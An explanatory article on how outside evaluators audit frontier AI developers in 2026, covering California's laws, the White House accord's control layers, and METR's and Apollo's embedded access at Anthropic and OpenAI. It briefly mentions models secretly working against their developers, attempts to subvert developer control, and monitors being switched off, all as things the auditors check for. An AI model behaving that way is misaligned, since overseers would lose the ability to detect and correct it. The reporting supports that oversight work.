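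SB 53 does not require an outside audit of whether a developer follows its framework. California's two newer laws concern the auditors. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom also asked experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should have to work inside the leading AI companies and what counts as an adequate audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind the auditor bills, warned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can create a conflict of interest. A registry can make evaluators easier to identify, but it doesn't remove that conflict.

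Brundage and colleagues found that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act covers problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots, while the EU's code partly covers them. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to comply with either American law without having examined those problems.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four layers of control:

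- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intended to monitor only its public products, an auditor could confirm that the monitoring worked as intended even though nobody monitored the company's internal tests. The auditor would have verified that the company followed its policy, but not that the policy was good enough.

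Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. The US government had prepared a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models, but in August the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework, according to Semafor.

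### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise the same day.

Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how the models are built.

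METR may say what kind of information it has removed and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has also encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these rights. METR is the only one in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A statement that independent evaluators have checked Anthropic's models could therefore refer to very different kinds of check.

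### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Their terms differ from one another and are mostly stricter than METR's at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |
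| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | A team on site for six weeks, with approved models, documents and researchers | Its assessment of those tests |
| METR | Model behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | To be agreed, but narrower than METR had proposed | Findings from two assessments |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

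OpenAI says the assessments will complement its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. It helps auditors by dividing a broad assurance into testable claims. Apollo will assess four such claims from OpenAI's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. Another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If the claim about detection is false, finding no attempts in the logs would prove very little.

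A safety case can also lead an auditor to miss problems that the developer left out. An auditor who tests only the listed claims might confirm them all without discovering that the safety case omits a whole category of workloads. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen their investigation when they find something unexpected.

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to describe these limits publicly as essential to the agreement. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can publish it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report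 the refusal.

Critics say OpenAI has not given the assessors the employee-level access that Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which may affect the magazine's view. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

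The criticism about access to staff seems the most serious. An outsider might first hear about an unauthorised message board, or a monitor that someone has switched off, in an informal conversation. But if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything substantial, so an employee with bad news might well decide to say nothing.

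In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious about speaking to assessors.

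CNBC also reported that how to fund evaluators remained unresolved. Brundage and colleagues would bar companies from paying for their own audits at AAL-3 and above, but no other source of money is yet large enough to support audits across the industry.

By December 2026, evaluators had completed several reviews with narrower access, including METR's evaluations of particular models and its six-day investigation at OpenAI. The longer embedded assessments had only recently begun. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI will run until about March 2027. Its two reports should be an early test of how much an assessor can establish and publish when the company controls the assessor's access to staff.
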